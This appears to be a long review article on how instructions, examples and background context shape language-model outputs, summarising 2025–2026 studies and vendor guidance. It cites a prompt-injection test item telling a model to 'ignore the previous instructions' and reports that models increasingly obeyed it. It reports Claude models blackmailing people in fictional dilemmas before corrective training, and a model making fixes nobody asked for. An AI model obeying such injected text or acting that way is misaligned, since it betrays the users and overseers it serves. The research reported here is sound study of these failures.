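| Write about animals | No | Yes | 40% | 94% | 73% |
| Write about geography | No | Yes | 42% | 79% | 51% |
| Average of the eight tasks | Yes | Yes | 38% | 57% | 70% |

Varied answers greatly increased compliance for Gemma-3 27B and GPT-5.2, while having to use the question made little difference. Camassa and Shiller conclude that output variety is the main reason compliance is higher on some tasks.

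The researchers suggest that this happens because of induction heads, attention heads that find an earlier passage resembling the current one and copy what came next. After ten questions with the answer "EU", an induction head can simply copy "EU". When the inserted answers are ten different French sentences, there is no single answer to copy, so the model has to represent "translate into French" as a task to continue the pattern. This explanation is plausible, but the researchers didn't examine the models' internal activity.

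Llama 3.3 70B doesn't fit the conclusion. Camassa and Shiller call it a partial exception because it complied nearly all the time in both further conditions, which would leave little room for a difference. But it complied only 73% and 51% of the time with varied answers, compared with 99% with "USA". Variety seems to have reduced its compliance, and Llama 3.1 70B also did worse with tasks than with fixed answers, so only two models support the conclusion. The varied answers were also longer than the fixed ones, so length could be part of the explanation. Testing an instruction to repeat the same long paragraph every time would help separate the effects of length and variety.

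### What reasoning changes

Extended reasoning raised compliance sharply in the two models that Camassa and Shiller tested with and without it. With fixed answers, compliance rose from 17% to 64% in GPT-5.2 and from 2% to 68% in Hermes-4 70B. With tasks, it rose from 57% to 92% in GPT-5.2 and from 4% to 60% in Hermes-4. The main results leave reasoning off for these two models, so they probably overstate the problem for users of recent models, who often have it switched on.

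Hermes-4's written reasoning fails in several ways. In one trial with seven or eight earlier answers of "EU", it wrote that the user had asked for "USA", that the earlier answers were a mistake, and that it would answer "USA" from then on, but then it answered "EU". It seems to have copied the earlier answers despite its reasoning. In another trial, told to say "I hate being helpful", it wrote that the assistant's programming might rule out negative statements, and continued with "I love being helpful".

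Models' predictions about their own behavior were also unreliable. In some fixed-answer trials, the researchers asked the model before the final question whether it would follow the instruction or the pattern. The predictions were right 83.5% of the time, but mostly because models that nearly always continued the pattern also predicted that they would. Llama 3.3 70B predicted that it would follow the instruction in 14% of trials but followed it in 93%.

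The request for a prediction also served as a reminder, since it named both the instructed behaviour and the pattern. Compliance rose in six models and fell in seven, and the average hardly changed. GPT-5.2 went from 10% to 33%, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 went from 41% to 14%. If models had simply lost track of an instruction many turns back, the reminder should have helped most of them.

### Is continuing the pattern a mistake?

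The user in these trials never complains about the pattern, so a model that continues it may have inferred that the user is happy with it. Similarly, if a manager asks for reports to be filed by date but never complained when the previous assistant filed forty of them by customer, a new assistant might reasonably keep filing by customer. In a trial with 43 French translations, Hermes-4 reasoned along these lines and concluded that the user had probably meant French and that the word "Russian" in the instruction was the error.

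People can also follow the evidence rather than the instruction, as one undergraduate did in Webson and colleagues' pilot study. But that participant received feedback after every answer, while the user in Camassa and Shiller's trials gives none.

*IHEval* (2025) tested whether models follow a formatting instruction in the current turn when it conflicts with one from an earlier turn. Models scored 84.2, close to their 85.9 in a reference setting. The paper describes this result as expected, because instruction tuning typically trains models to follow the latest request when a user changes their mind.

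A new command can override a pattern of examples, even when an earlier instruction supports the pattern. In another task from the Inverse Scaling Prize, the prompt asks the model to capitalise sentences and not to follow any instructions inside them, and gives four solved examples. The last sentence tells the model to ignore the previous instructions and list the Seven Dwarfs. McKenzie and colleagues found that models got better at this task up to a certain amount of training, then got worse as they began to obey the command instead of capitalising it.

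In both of those tests, however, the later text contained an explicit request. In Camassa and Shiller's trials, the user asks for one behaviour in every answer and never withdraws the request, so a model would have to infer a change of mind from silence. That may be reasonable after 43 turns but hardly after one, and with fixed answers four models were already at 50% or below after a single contrary turn. If silence were a good reason to continue the pattern, reasoning should also make models continue it more often, but both models continued it much less often with reasoning.

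In the most direct test, the user tells the model that some of the assistant's answers will be inserted, that this will stop at some point, and that the model should take care to give the instructed answer. This removes any reason to read the earlier answers as what the user really wants. Camassa and Shiller ran this test on six models with the "USA" instruction, and the table shows how often each model complied.

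| Model | Without the explanation | With the explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3 12B | 14% | 54% |
| Gemma-3 27B | 8% | 35% |
| GPT-5.2 | 73% | 90% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 37% | 46% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 7% | 11% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 100% | 52% |
| Average | 40% | 48% |

(GPT-5.2's 73% is so far above its result in the main experiment that it probably had reasoning switched on.)

Five of the six models improved, but the average gain of 8 points wasn't statistically significant (95% confidence interval from −25 to +41 points). The interval is wide because Llama 3.3 70B went from perfect compliance to about half. Camassa and Shiller attribute this drop to noise, since they ran only 15 trials at each conversation length. Noise is unlikely to account for it, because a model that nearly always complies would almost never fail half the time, even in 15 trials. The explanation may instead have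 confused Llama, because it mentions the answer "EU" alongside the instruction.

Among the other five models, average compliance rose from 28% to 47%, about a quarter of the way to full compliance. Some of the gain may come from the explanation repeating the instruction rather than from the information about the inserted answers. So a reasonable reading of the user's silence probably explains some of the pattern-following but not most of it. Gemini 2.5 Flash still failed to answer "USA" in 89% of trials after the user had ruled that reading out.

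Nobody has measured how often a person would say "EU" in the same position, so a comparison with people would help. Another useful test would be to have the user object after the first wrong answer. If the model had only been deferring to what the user seemed to want, it should then return to the instruction at once.

In ordinary use, nobody inserts wrong answers, so contrary turns build up only when the model makes an error and the user doesn't correct it. One error has little effect in most of the tasks. With a single contrary turn, both Llama models still complied every time, and OLMo 3.1 32B complied 94% of the time. The risk is probably greater in tasks with short, repetitive answers, such as sorting hundreds of messages into categories within one conversation. Starting a new conversation after an error would remove the contrary turn from the context.

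## When do examples guide a model better than instructions?

Examples can guide a model better than instructions when they settle the format, tone or borderline cases that an instruction leaves open. Suppose a company wants a model to sort customer complaints into "billing", "delivery" and "product", and a customer writes, "You charged me for a parcel that never came." An instruction to sort complaints by their main problem doesn't settle whether this is billing or delivery, but an example that labels it "delivery" does. The example also shows that the answer should be a single lower-case word with no explanation. If the model has to write replies too, one sample reply conveys the tone more exactly than "friendly but professional", which could describe very different letters.

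However, an example doesn't show which of its features matter. The parcel complaint fits the rule "file each complaint under the fault that caused the others", but it also fits "file anything about a parcel under delivery". The two rules give different answers for the next complaint, "My parcel came on time, but you charged me twice." An instruction can state the first rule. It can also include an exception, such as that any complaint about an injury goes to the safety team, whatever else it mentions. An example about a burn from a kettle wouldn't show whether the safety team should also get a complaint about a kettle that caught fire but hurt nobody.

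Prohibitions are especially hard to show. Suppose that replies must never promise a refund, and that one reply in ten would promise one if nobody had forbidden it. The Bayesian account of examples shows why. If a share p of ordinary replies has some feature, n samples that fit a rule about it multiply the odds of that rule by these amounts:

rule that every reply has the feature: (1 / p)ⁿ

rule that no reply has the feature: (1 / (1 − p))ⁿ

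If an opening phrase normally appears in one reply in ten, two samples that share it multiply the odds of the rule "always open like this" by 100. If promises of a refund are equally common, two samples without one multiply the odds of the rule "never promise a refund" by only 1.23. It takes 22 such samples to multiply those odds by 10, whereas an instruction can state the rule in four words.

So examples should work better than instructions for some parts of a task and worse for others. Few experiments test this directly. Most compare an instruction alone with the same instruction plus examples, which measures what the examples add but not whether examples alone would do better than the instruction alone.

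### A detailed instruction against one example

Fodeh, Puthiaraju and colleagues (2026), in *STaR-DRO*, set models a task much like sorting complaints. The models read messages between patients and clinicians at an American hospital system, labelled what each sentence was doing (such as giving information or sharing a decision), and quoted the passage that justified the label. The researchers compared a short instruction with a detailed one, which included rules for telling similar labels apart, steps to reason through, a strict output format and a final checklist. They scored labels and quotations with a measure called F1:

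F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Precision is the share of the model's labels or quotations that are correct, and recall is the share of the correct labels or quotations that the model found. Each cell in the table gives the F1 score for labels, then the F1 score for quotations, both out of 100.

| Llama model, by weights | Short instruction | Short instruction, one example | Detailed instruction | Detailed instruction, one example | Detailed instruction, two examples |
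|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 27.6 / 10.3 | 25.0 / 6.8 | 24.7 / 8.5 | 31.0 / 16.5 | 35.4 / 30.0 |
| 3 billion | 30.4 / 15.7 | 39.8 / 32.5 | 39.7 / 50.4 | 43.4 / 52.8 | 50.1 / 52.9 |
| 8 billion | 0.0 / 42.7 | 51.1 / 36.4 | 52.8 / 65.7 | 55.0 / 59.0 | 60.0 / 59.2 |
| 70 billion | 64.5 / 71.0 | 64.6 / 66.9 | 68.9 / 84.7 | 69.6 / 82.3 | 71.0 / 83.7 |

On the three smaller models, one example had about the same effect on labels as the detailed instruction. The 8-billion-weight model scored zero without either, which is worse than guessing, so it probably wrote its labels in a form the scoring program rejected, a problem that either one fixed. The largest model gained nothing from the example and 4 points from the detailed instruction.

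The results for quotations were different. The detailed instruction raised the score of the three larger models by 14 to 35 points, while the example lowered it in every model except the one with 3 billion weights. With the short instruction, the largest model found 90% of the right passages, but only 59% of its quotations were right. The detailed instruction raised the share of right quotations to 85%, and the example lowered it to 55%. The model seems to have quoted passages it should have left out. A correct quotation in an example doesn't show that an additional one would be wrong, which fits the argument about prohibitions.

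For the smallest model, the detailed instruction and the example each lowered the label score when used alone, but together they raised it to 31.0, and a second example raised it to 35.4. Fodeh and colleagues suggest that examples help small models carry out a dense instruction. Every model got its best label score from the detailed instruction with two examples, although the examples made the two largest models' quotations somewhat less accurate.

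The comparison was uneven because it tested one example against a long instruction that experts had tailored to the task. Twenty examples chosen with the same effort might produce a different result. The paper also reports scores for the short instruction with two examples, but they are identical to the scores without examples, probably because of a copying error.

### What examples add for base and tuned models

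A base model has more to gain from examples because it hasn't been trained to answer requests. In *FEWMMBENCH*, Dogan, Kesen and colleagues (2026) tested 26 models with up to 9 billion weights on multiple-choice questions about images. The table shows the accuracy of three pairs of models with no examples and with four examples chosen at random.

| Model | Version | No examples | Four examples |
|---|---|---|---|
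| Qwen2-VL, 2 billion weights | Base | 18.4% | 62.2% |
| Qwen2-VL, 2 billion weights | Tuned | 65.5% | 68.3% |
| Qwen2-VL, 7 billion weights | Base | 36.2% | 79.1% |
| Qwen2-VL, 7 billion weights | Tuned | 76.0% | 80.2% |
| xGen-MM, 4 billion weights | Base | 15.8% | 38.4% |
| xGen-MM, 4 billion weights | Tuned | 70.0% | 68.8% |

(The paper labels the fourth row as a 2-billion-weight model, apparently by mistake.)

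Four examples improved the larger Qwen base model slightly more than instruction tuning did. But the questions had two to four options, so guessing would score at least 25%, and two of the base models started below that. Much of their gain must come from learning to give an answer in a recognisable form. The tuned models already did that, and examples raised or lowered most of their scores by a few points. The largest loss was about 7 points, for LLaVA-NeXT-Interleave. Eight examples were no better than four, and examples that resembled the question were no better than random ones.

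Examples can also raise a model's score by suiting a flawed scoring program. *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (Cheng, Pan and colleagues, 2025) found this with GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The prompt told the model to put its final answer in a box, but common scoring programs take the last number in the output as the answer. Worked examples that ended with "So the answer is" and a number led models to write answers that these programs could read. Some of the benefit remained when the researchers replaced everything in the examples except that phrase with "xxx". Once the researchers corrected the scoring, models such as Qwen2.5 did at least as well without examples in nearly every comparison. Weaker or older models, such as Llama-2-7B, still improved clearly with examples, which suggests that they also learned something about the solutions.

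When models sort texts, the benefit of examples depends heavily on what the examples show. *Few-Shot Degradation Is Not What It Seems* (Ovcharov, 2026) tested models on sorting Ukrainian news texts by topic and court cases by outcome, with seven categories in each task. Among the ten models that gave usable answers, examples raised accuracy by an average of 24 points on news and 3.4 points on court cases. Part of the gain on news again seems to come from showing models the form of the answer, since Mistral 7B rose from 6.9%, half of what guessing would score, to 54.4%. Qwen3 14B rose from 40% to 75%, and the examples may also have shown it where one topic ends and the next begins.

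The sample court cases were much less informative. Ovcharov cut each one to 300 characters to fit it into the prompt, although the originals typically run from 5,000 to 30,000. The opening of a case and its outcome can hardly show why the court decided as it did, so the small gain may be due more to these short examples than to the nature of legal work. Llama 3.3 70B did slightly worse with examples on both tasks, getting five fewer of 204 news texts and two fewer of 196 cases right. Ovcharov concludes that examples actively harm this model, but differences this small could easily be chance.

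How much examples helped also depended on model strength in *Generics and Default Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025), which tested what models infer from generalisations such as "birds fly". Examples raised Claude 3 Haiku's score by 25 points and a small Llama 2 model's by 29. They made little difference to most of the strongest models, and lowered Claude 3 Opus's score by 7 points.

### How many examples

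A few well-chosen examples often work as well as many. In *How Many Examples, and Which Ones?*, Dikaios, Perikos and Hatzilygeroudis (2026) tested five small tuned models on judging whether one sentence follows from another. A few representative examples matched or beat larger sets. With only one example, accuracy depended on which answer it showed. Similarly, if a company uses a model to sort complaints and gives it a single sample, that sample may affect how the model uses all the categories, so one example per category is a safer minimum.

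Adding many more examples to a prompt can eventually lower accuracy. *AdapShot* (2026) reports that Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on a set of science questions fell from 76% with 256 examples to 73% with 512. In *Unveiling the Learning Mind of Language Models* (2025), accuracy rose and then declined, dropping sharply beyond 900 examples. Sometimes the first example causes most of the loss. *In-Context Collapse in Vision-Language Models and How to Mitigate it?* (2026) attributes 86% to 100% of the total loss in accuracy to the first example in three small models that read images. Yet one of them, Qwen2.5-VL-3B, gained about 4 points from four examples in tests by Dogan and colleagues, so a model that loses accuracy on one task may gain on another.

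### Rules and sentences in a grammar book

A grammar book contains both explanations and example sentences, so researchers can give a model one without the other. In 2024, Tanzer and colleagues reported that models could translate to and from Kalamang, a newly documented language absent from their training, after reading a 500-page grammar of it. This suggested that a model can learn a language from written rules. In *Can LLMs Really Learn to Translate a Low-Resource Language*, Aycock, Stap and colleagues (2024) separated the book's explanations from its examples to find out which helped. The table shows how closely translations of 100 test sentences by Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash overlapped with reference translations, scored out of 100.

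| Material in the prompt | Tokens | Into Kalamang | Into English |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 11.0 | 12.7 |
| The book's explanations | 81,300 | 22.6 | 27.5 |
| A word list | 9,000 | 29.1 | 27.9 |
| The book's translated sentences and words | 18,300 | 30.8 | 34.7 |
| The whole book | 99,600 | 34.4 | 34.4 |
| Sentences chosen to match the words in each test item | 800 | 38.9 | 33.4 |

Most of the gain came from the book's examples, so the results don't show that a model can learn a language from written rules. The book's sentences and word pairs alone did as well as the whole book for translation into English, and produced about 85% of the book's gain for translation into Kalamang. Aycock and colleagues attribute the rest of the gain to vocabulary, because scores rose with the share of the test items' words that appeared in the prompt, and the explanations gave no significant benefit beyond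 the words they contained.

But this is weak evidence that examples are a better way to convey a rule. When translating into Kalamang, the model scored almost as well with a plain word list as with example sentences. It mostly lacked vocabulary, such as "sor" for "fish", which an explanation of word order doesn't provide.

Rules did help slightly when the task was about grammar. Gemini was up to 3 points better at telling real Kalamang sentences from scrambled ones when it had a list of grammatical features from a standard database as well as the book's sentences. The whole book worked no better than the sentences alone, so the form of the rules may matter as well as their content. When a model already knew some of the language, long explanations could make its translations worse. Gemini's translations into Guarani, which is spoken in Paraguay, scored 26.6 with no material, 25.8 with the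 sentences and 19.3 with the explanations. These results come from a small 2024 model, and later models may make better use of a grammar.

### Worked solutions for reasoning models

For years, researchers got models to reason by showing them worked solutions. Models trained to reason before they answer seem to need these less, and DeepSeek evaluated its reasoning model without them. In *From Harm to Help*, Wang, Liang and colleagues (2025) tested five reasoning models with up to 32 billion weights on problems from AIME 2025, the American mathematics competition. Before each problem, they placed similar problems with high-quality solutions by DeepSeek-R1. One worked solution lowered accuracy by roughly 6% to 16%, and three lowered it by up to 35%. On difficult science questions, three lowered it by 4% to 8%.

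Wang and colleagues blame two failures: models copy steps from a problem that only looks similar, and they miss the part of the method that would carry over. In one problem, nobody in a row of 16 chairs may have neighbours on both sides. The worked solution had ruled out certain adjacent pairs, and the model then ruled out all of them, which is stricter than the problem requires. The paper's example of copying is less convincing. The problem is about numbers that use each digit from 1 to 8 once and are divisible by 22. The model concluded that the digits in odd and even positions each add up to 18, which the paper treats as a mistake. The conclusion is correct, because the digits total 36 and no other split makes the number divisible by 11.

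Turning the worked solutions into something close to instructions did help. In Wang and colleagues' method, the model compares the solved problem with the new one, writes down which techniques should carry over, and then solves the new problem using only those notes. On AIME, GPT-4.1, which isn't a reasoning model, rose from 34% without examples to 48%, while OpenAI's reasoning model o1-mini gained 2.7 points. The company with the complaints could do something similar by asking a model to state the rule behind the sample decisions, correcting that rule, and using it as the instruction.

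Chung, Liu and colleagues (2026) found in *Many-Shot CoT-ICL* that reasoning models improve as the number of worked solutions in the prompt grows. Qwen3-14B solved 66% of geometry problems with 16 worked solutions and 73% with 128, and its own reasoning became 24% shorter. With reasoning switched off, it solved only 66% with 128. Models not trained to reason had unstable results on such problems and often got worse with more worked solutions, although they steadily got better at classifying short texts as examples were added.

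These findings conflict less than they seem to. An improvement between 16 and 128 worked solutions doesn't show that 128 are better than none. The studies also chose examples differently. Wang and colleagues picked the most similar problems, but Chung and colleagues found that in mathematics similar problems made worse examples than dissimilar ones, because two questions can be worded alike and need different methods. Similar examples worked better for sorting bank customers' messages. Arranging 64 worked solutions so that each led gradually to the next also raised scores on one mathematics task by up to 5.4 points.

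There is little evidence on newer models. Examples helped GPT-6.1-Terra and Gemini 3.8 Flash with the puzzle about fruit on a hidden grid, but Matsutani and colleagues had switched reasoning off or set it to low. The instruction was only to complete the pattern, so the experiment didn't compare examples with a written explanation of the task. A fair test would add a prompt that describes the grid and the rule for moving across it.

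### Principles and examples in training

A similar question arises in training, though training may not work as prompting does. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tried to stop Claude models from taking harmful actions, such as blackmail, in fictional dilemmas. Training Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples of an assistant resisting similar temptations lowered its rate of misconduct only from 22% to 15%. When the assistant in the examples also explained its values, the rate fell to about 3%. But training on cases like the test did not reduce misconduct on separate audits. Training on a much smaller set of conversations, in which the assistant advised users on their own ethical dilemmas, worked as well on the test and better on an audit. The effects of training on documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave, also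 carried over to situations unlike the documents. Kutasov and colleagues judge that principles and examples work best together. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) found that two models trained on identical examples can adopt different values if they are first trained on different documents about how they should behave. In training too, then, the same examples seem to fit more than one principle.

### Conditions that favour each

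Most of the evidence in this table comes from models with 70 billion parameters or fewer. No study has compared examples and instructions of equal length and quality across all these conditions.

| Condition | What to use | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| A base model | Examples | Accuracy on image questions rose by 23 to 44 points (Dogan and colleagues) |
| Categories with unclear boundaries | Examples that show the deciding details | Large gains on news topics, small ones on shortened court cases (Ovcharov) |
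| Words or facts the model lacks | Examples or a list that contains them | Translation into Kalamang (Aycock and colleagues) |
| Limits on what to include, exceptions and prohibitions | Instructions | Precision of quotations (Fodeh and colleagues); the argument from odds |
| A familiar task and a strong tuned model | Instructions, with an example if the format is unusual | School mathematics with corrected scoring (Cheng and colleagues) |
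| Hard problems and a reasoning model | Instructions, or written lessons drawn from examples | AIME problems (Wang and colleagues) |
| Many similar labels with detailed definitions | Both | Best label scores in all four models (Fodeh and colleagues) |
| A small tuned model and a long instruction | Both | Each lowered the label score alone, and together they raised it (Fodeh and colleagues) |

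## What does background context add, and when does it hurt?

A user can also leave a request as it is and add background, such as a product manual, the reason for the request or an earlier letter. Suppose a company asks a model, "Write a reply to the customer who wants to know when the parcel will arrive." The table adds one kind of background at a time. The last column gives the expected effect on a capable model's reply, not a measured result.

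| Background | Added text | Expected reply |
|---|---|---|
| None | | An apology and a suggestion to check the tracking page |
| Missing facts | "The parcel left our warehouse on Monday, and delivery takes three days." | Names Thursday as the delivery date |
| Purpose | "A phone assistant will read the reply to the customer." | Short sentences without links or lists |
| Style | "Dear Ms Novak, Good news! Your lamp is ready. Warm regards, Tom" | Similar tone, greeting and length |

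Background context can supply facts the model can't know from training. Google's *Prompt design strategies*, a guide to its Gemini models, gives the example of a router with a slowly blinking yellow light. Without more context, Gemini suggests restarting the router and modem. When the prompt includes the router's troubleshooting guide, Gemini suggests checking the network cable, which is that guide's advice for a slowly blinking light.

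If the user explains the purpose of a request, the model can work out instructions that the user didn't write. According to Anthropic's *Prompting best practices*, telling a model never to use ellipses works better when the user adds that a text-to-speech program will read the answer aloud and can't pronounce them. A model that takes this reason into account should also avoid tables and web addresses, which the user didn't mention.

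A prompt's style works more like an example. Anthropic notes that removing Markdown, the symbols that mark headings and bold text, from a prompt can reduce the Markdown in the answer. As with any example, the model has to infer which features to copy, so after seeing the letter to Ms Novak, it could open a reply about a lost parcel with "Good news!"

Background can change behaviour even when it contains no request. Willison (2026) quotes Anthropic's tests of Claude Fable 5.2 on small coding tasks. When the prompt presented the code as someone else's or didn't mention an owner, the model tended to add to the existing structure, even if that duplicated code. When the prompt described the code as the model's own, it often merged the duplicates and sometimes made related fixes nobody had asked for. But in Okamoto and colleagues' purchasing experiment, mentioning a regulation worked much less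 reliably than a command, so a user who needs a particular action should still ask for it.

### Learning from a supplied text

Supplying missing facts helps only if the model uses them. To test whether models do, Dou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built CL-bench, a benchmark with 500 contexts and 1,899 tasks. Experts filled the contexts with knowledge that was unlikely to be in models' training data. They invented some of it, such as the legal system of a fictional country, altered real facts, and chose obscure or very recent material. When the researchers left out the contexts, the model they tested solved less than 1% of the tasks from memory.

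The experts also wrote 31,607 yes-or-no criteria, about 17 per task. An answer counted as correct only if it met every criterion for its task. The table shows the share of tasks that the models solved with reasoning on. GPT-5.1 did best of the ten models.

| What the context contains | Tasks | GPT-5.1 | Average of ten models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specialist knowledge, such as invented financial products | 663 | 25.3% | 17.9% |
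| Rules, such as those of a new game or programming language | 566 | 23.7% | 17.3% |
| Procedures, such as a product manual | 471 | 23.8% | 18.5% |
| Data or a simulated environment, such as measurements of electrons in a magnetic field | 199 | 18.1% | 11.7% |
| All tasks | 1,899 | 23.7% | 17.2% |

Claude Opus 4.5 came second with 21.1%, and DeepSeek V3.2 came last with 13.2%. Making GPT-5.1 reason at length rather than briefly raised its score by only 2.5 points. All ten models date from 2025, so the scores don't show how well models from late 2026 learn from context.

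The scores look worse than the answers probably were, because one missed criterion fails a whole task. If a model meets each criterion with probability p, and the criteria are independent, then

probability of solving a task with 17 criteria = p¹⁷

For p = 0.92 this gives 24%, about GPT-5.1's score. But criteria for the same task probably tend to pass or fail together, in which case GPT-5.1 met fewer than 92% of them. The strict rule also magnifies mistakes by the judge, which was GPT-5.1 itself. A judge that wrongly failed one criterion in 20 would reject more than half of all perfect answers. Human reviewers checked 100 answers and found the judge right more than 90% of the time.

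Dou and colleagues also sorted the failures by type, and many answers had several faults. Depending on the model, 55% to 66% of failures involved ignoring something in the context, 60% to 66% misapplying it, and 33% to 46% breaking a format instruction. Higher-scoring models ignored less of the context but misapplied it about as often as the others.

In one task, a user of a fictional drone-delivery system asked Gemini 3 Pro to launch a drone in gusty wind with a function that bypasses the safety checks. Gemini correctly refused because the documentation contained no such function. But the plan it offered instead left out the required request for airspace, the drone's number and the destination, all of which were in the prompt.

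CL-bench shows that models can apply rules and facts they had not seen before, since scores rose from almost nothing to as much as 24% once the models had the context. Dou and colleagues point out that the reasoning skills were not new, so the result is compatible with a mild selection view, in which models apply familiar methods to new material. The models did worst when they had to work out a law from data, and better when the context stated the rule. This suggests that written rules help more than raw cases, although the tasks with data also had the longest inputs and differed in other ways.

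### Instruction files for coding agents

Many software projects now include a file of background information for coding agents, usually named AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md. It typically describes the project's layout, build and test commands, and style rules. Agents load it automatically when they start a job.

Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating AGENTS.md*, tested whether these files help. They gave four agents 300 tasks from a standard benchmark of popular projects that had no such file, and 138 new tasks from 12 less well-known projects whose developers had written one. The agents attempted the tasks without a file, with a model-generated file and, where one existed, with the developers' file. A task counted as solved if the agent's code passed all the tests.

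Generated files lowered the success rate by 0.5% on the standard benchmark and 2% on the new tasks, while the developers' files raised it by 2.4%. None of these changes was statistically significant, though the developers' files did significantly better than the generated ones. Generated files raised the cost of a task by 20% to 23% on average, and the developers' files by up to 19%.

The agents did follow the files. They used uv, a program for managing Python software, 1.6 times per task when the file mentioned it and fewer than 0.01 times when it didn't. Projects whose files mention uv are more likely to need it, but the agents used such tools more often with a file than without one. They also ran more tests and read more files, which explains much of the extra cost. GPT-5.2 also produced 14% to 22% more reasoning.

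Descriptions of the project's layout didn't help the agents reach the relevant files sooner. GPT-5.1 mini even took longer, partly because it searched for the instruction file and read it, sometimes more than once, although the text was already in its context.

The files changed what agents did without making them clearly more successful. However, the tests check whether code works, not whether it follows a project's naming rules or other conventions. A file that gets an agent to follow those conventions could be worth including even if it doesn't affect this score. All the projects also used Python, which models handle well.

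*Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (Khatri, 2026) reports a second experiment, with newer models and fewer tasks. Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 attempted 15 tasks from three projects, and Codex with GPT-5.5 attempted the same tasks and two more. Each agent did each task three times without background, three times with the whole context file in the prompt, and three times with a set of pages it could look up.

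| Background | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|
| None | 53.3% | 58.8% |
| Whole file in the prompt | 55.6% | 56.9% |
| Pages to look up | 55.6% | 52.9% |

These differences are small enough to be chance. But Khatri calculates that an experiment of this size would detect even a 30-point effect only 57% of the time, so it can't rule out a modest benefit. The experiment is most useful for the failures Khatri examined by hand, which came close to passing. In one, the agent had to renew a login token before it expired, but it wrote code that retried after a failure. In another, it built the right feature but with a bug. In neither case did the agent lack a fact about the project that a file could have supplied.

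On one project, one warning in the file, that the full set of tests takes more than 20 minutes, seems to have helped. Claude Code ran the full set 3.67 times per attempt without the warning, 2.44 times with the file in the prompt and 1.67 times when it could look up the same text. The average time per attempt fell by about 24%. The result covers only five tasks, Khatri noticed the pattern after the main analysis, and Codex didn't get faster. Still, the explanation makes sense, because an agent can see a project's layout by listing its folders but has to run the tests to find out how slow they are.

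### Longer contexts and more rules

Every model's score on CL-bench fell as inputs got longer. Claude Opus 4.5 scored more than 20 points lower on the longest inputs (over 120,000 tokens) than on the shortest (up to 15,000). (The paper also gives 65,000 tokens as the maximum length, which seems to contradict the figure for the longest group.) Length itself may not have caused the drop, because the tasks with data were the hardest and also had inputs averaging 16,700 tokens, twice as many as the tasks with specialist knowledge. Adding filler to the same task would be a better test of the effect of length.

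In Aycock and colleagues' experiment with Guarani, long grammar explanations lowered translation scores. The experiment is closer to such a test because only the reference material changed. But the explanations weren't filler, and the model may have misapplied them.

More rules make perfect compliance less likely even if the model follows each rule as reliably as before. If it follows each of n independent rules with probability p, then

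probability of following all n rules = pⁿ

If a model has an 86% chance of following each rule, independently of the others, it follows all the rules 47% of the time when there are five, 22% when there are ten, and less than 1% when there are 33.

*OCTOBENCH* (Ding, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested coding agents on 217 tasks, with an average of about 33 checks each. The checks covered instructions from the system prompt, the user, project files and tool descriptions, and the researchers made sure that these instructions didn't conflict. Three AI judges scored each run.

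| Model | Checks passed | Tasks with every check passed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 85.6% | 28.1% |
| MiniMax M2.1 | 83.9% | 18.2% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 80.9% | 14.7% |
| Doubao Seed 1.8 | 79.8% | 9.7% |

Claude Opus 4.5 completed 28% of the tasks without a violation, far more than the formula predicts for 33 independent rules. This is partly because some checks didn't apply in every run, but the failures also seem to be concentrated in certain tasks. A user with a long list of rules can therefore expect some tasks to have no violations and others to have several.

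To test whether a longer list also makes each rule harder to follow, researchers would have to give a model the same rule alone and then among 10 or 30 others. Ding and colleagues didn't vary the number of rules this way, and neither did Huang and colleagues in Harness-IF.

Unneeded material clearly costs money, but its effect on accuracy is less certain. One example is the layout descriptions in project files, which give information agents could find themselves. Gloaguen and colleagues found that neither the length of a file nor the removal of particular kinds of content from generated files significantly affected their results. In Qiu and colleagues' experiments, irrelevant numbers in worked arithmetic problems lowered the accuracy of a small Llama-2 model, but not that of the larger ones.

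Anthropic deleted over 80% of the system prompt of Claude Code, its coding agent, for models such as Claude Opus 5, with no measurable loss on its coding tests, according to its article *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* (2026). Some of the old rules had conflicted with users' requests and project files. One rule was to write no comments in code by default, although a user might want them or a complicated passage might need them. The new prompt instead has Claude match the surrounding code, including how many comments it has.

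The unchanged scores suggest that most of the deleted text had stopped helping these models, not that it had been harming them. The replacement for the rule on comments also shows a way to combine an instruction with context. It specifies which feature of the code to copy, which the model would otherwise have to guess from the code.

### What developers recommend

Anthropic, Google and OpenAI all tell users to be clear about what they want, but they differ on how much else to include. The table compares their main guides. OpenAI's guide, *Using GPT-6.2*, covers its newest models, while Google's includes specific advice for the older Gemini 3.

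| | Anthropic | Google | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examples | Use a few varied ones to set format, tone and structure | Always include some, but not too many | For visual work, supply a reference image |
| Background | Explain why an instruction matters | Supply the facts that the model needs | Describe the desired outcome, the project's conventions and which decisions need the user |
| Length and order | Put long documents before the question | Put all the context before the question, and split up complex prompts | Reconsider old instructions such as "be concise" |

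The guides disagree most about examples, and two of the companies give conflicting advice in their own guides. Google's Gemini guide recommends always including examples and suggests that clear ones can replace the instruction. Google Cloud's *Include few-shot examples* says that clear instructions should always accompany examples. Anthropic's general guide calls examples one of the most reliable ways to steer format and tone, but its article on Claude 5 models warns that examples of tool use confine these models to a narrow range of approaches.

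Anthropic's two positions are compatible because examples narrow the range of likely outputs. This helps when a company wants every reply in the same format, but hurts when an agent should look for the best way to use a tool. Google's advice to always include examples is harder to defend, because strong tuned models often gain little from them and some reasoning models do worse with them.

OpenAI's *Prompt engineering* says that its GPT models need more explicit instructions than its reasoning models do. *Appendix 01*, an unofficial summary of OpenAI's guidance, reports that OpenAI advises trying reasoning models without examples first. That advice fits the experiments with mathematics problems better than Google's does.

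The advice to explain purposes has less direct support. Anthropic's tests with code ownership show that a sentence of background can change how a model works, but they don't compare a bare rule with the same rule plus a reason. A reason can also make a model less likely to follow a rule, as the low fine did for some models in Okamoto and colleagues' experiment. A user should probably give a reason that makes the rule seem necessary and avoid details, such as a fine, that put a price on breaking it.

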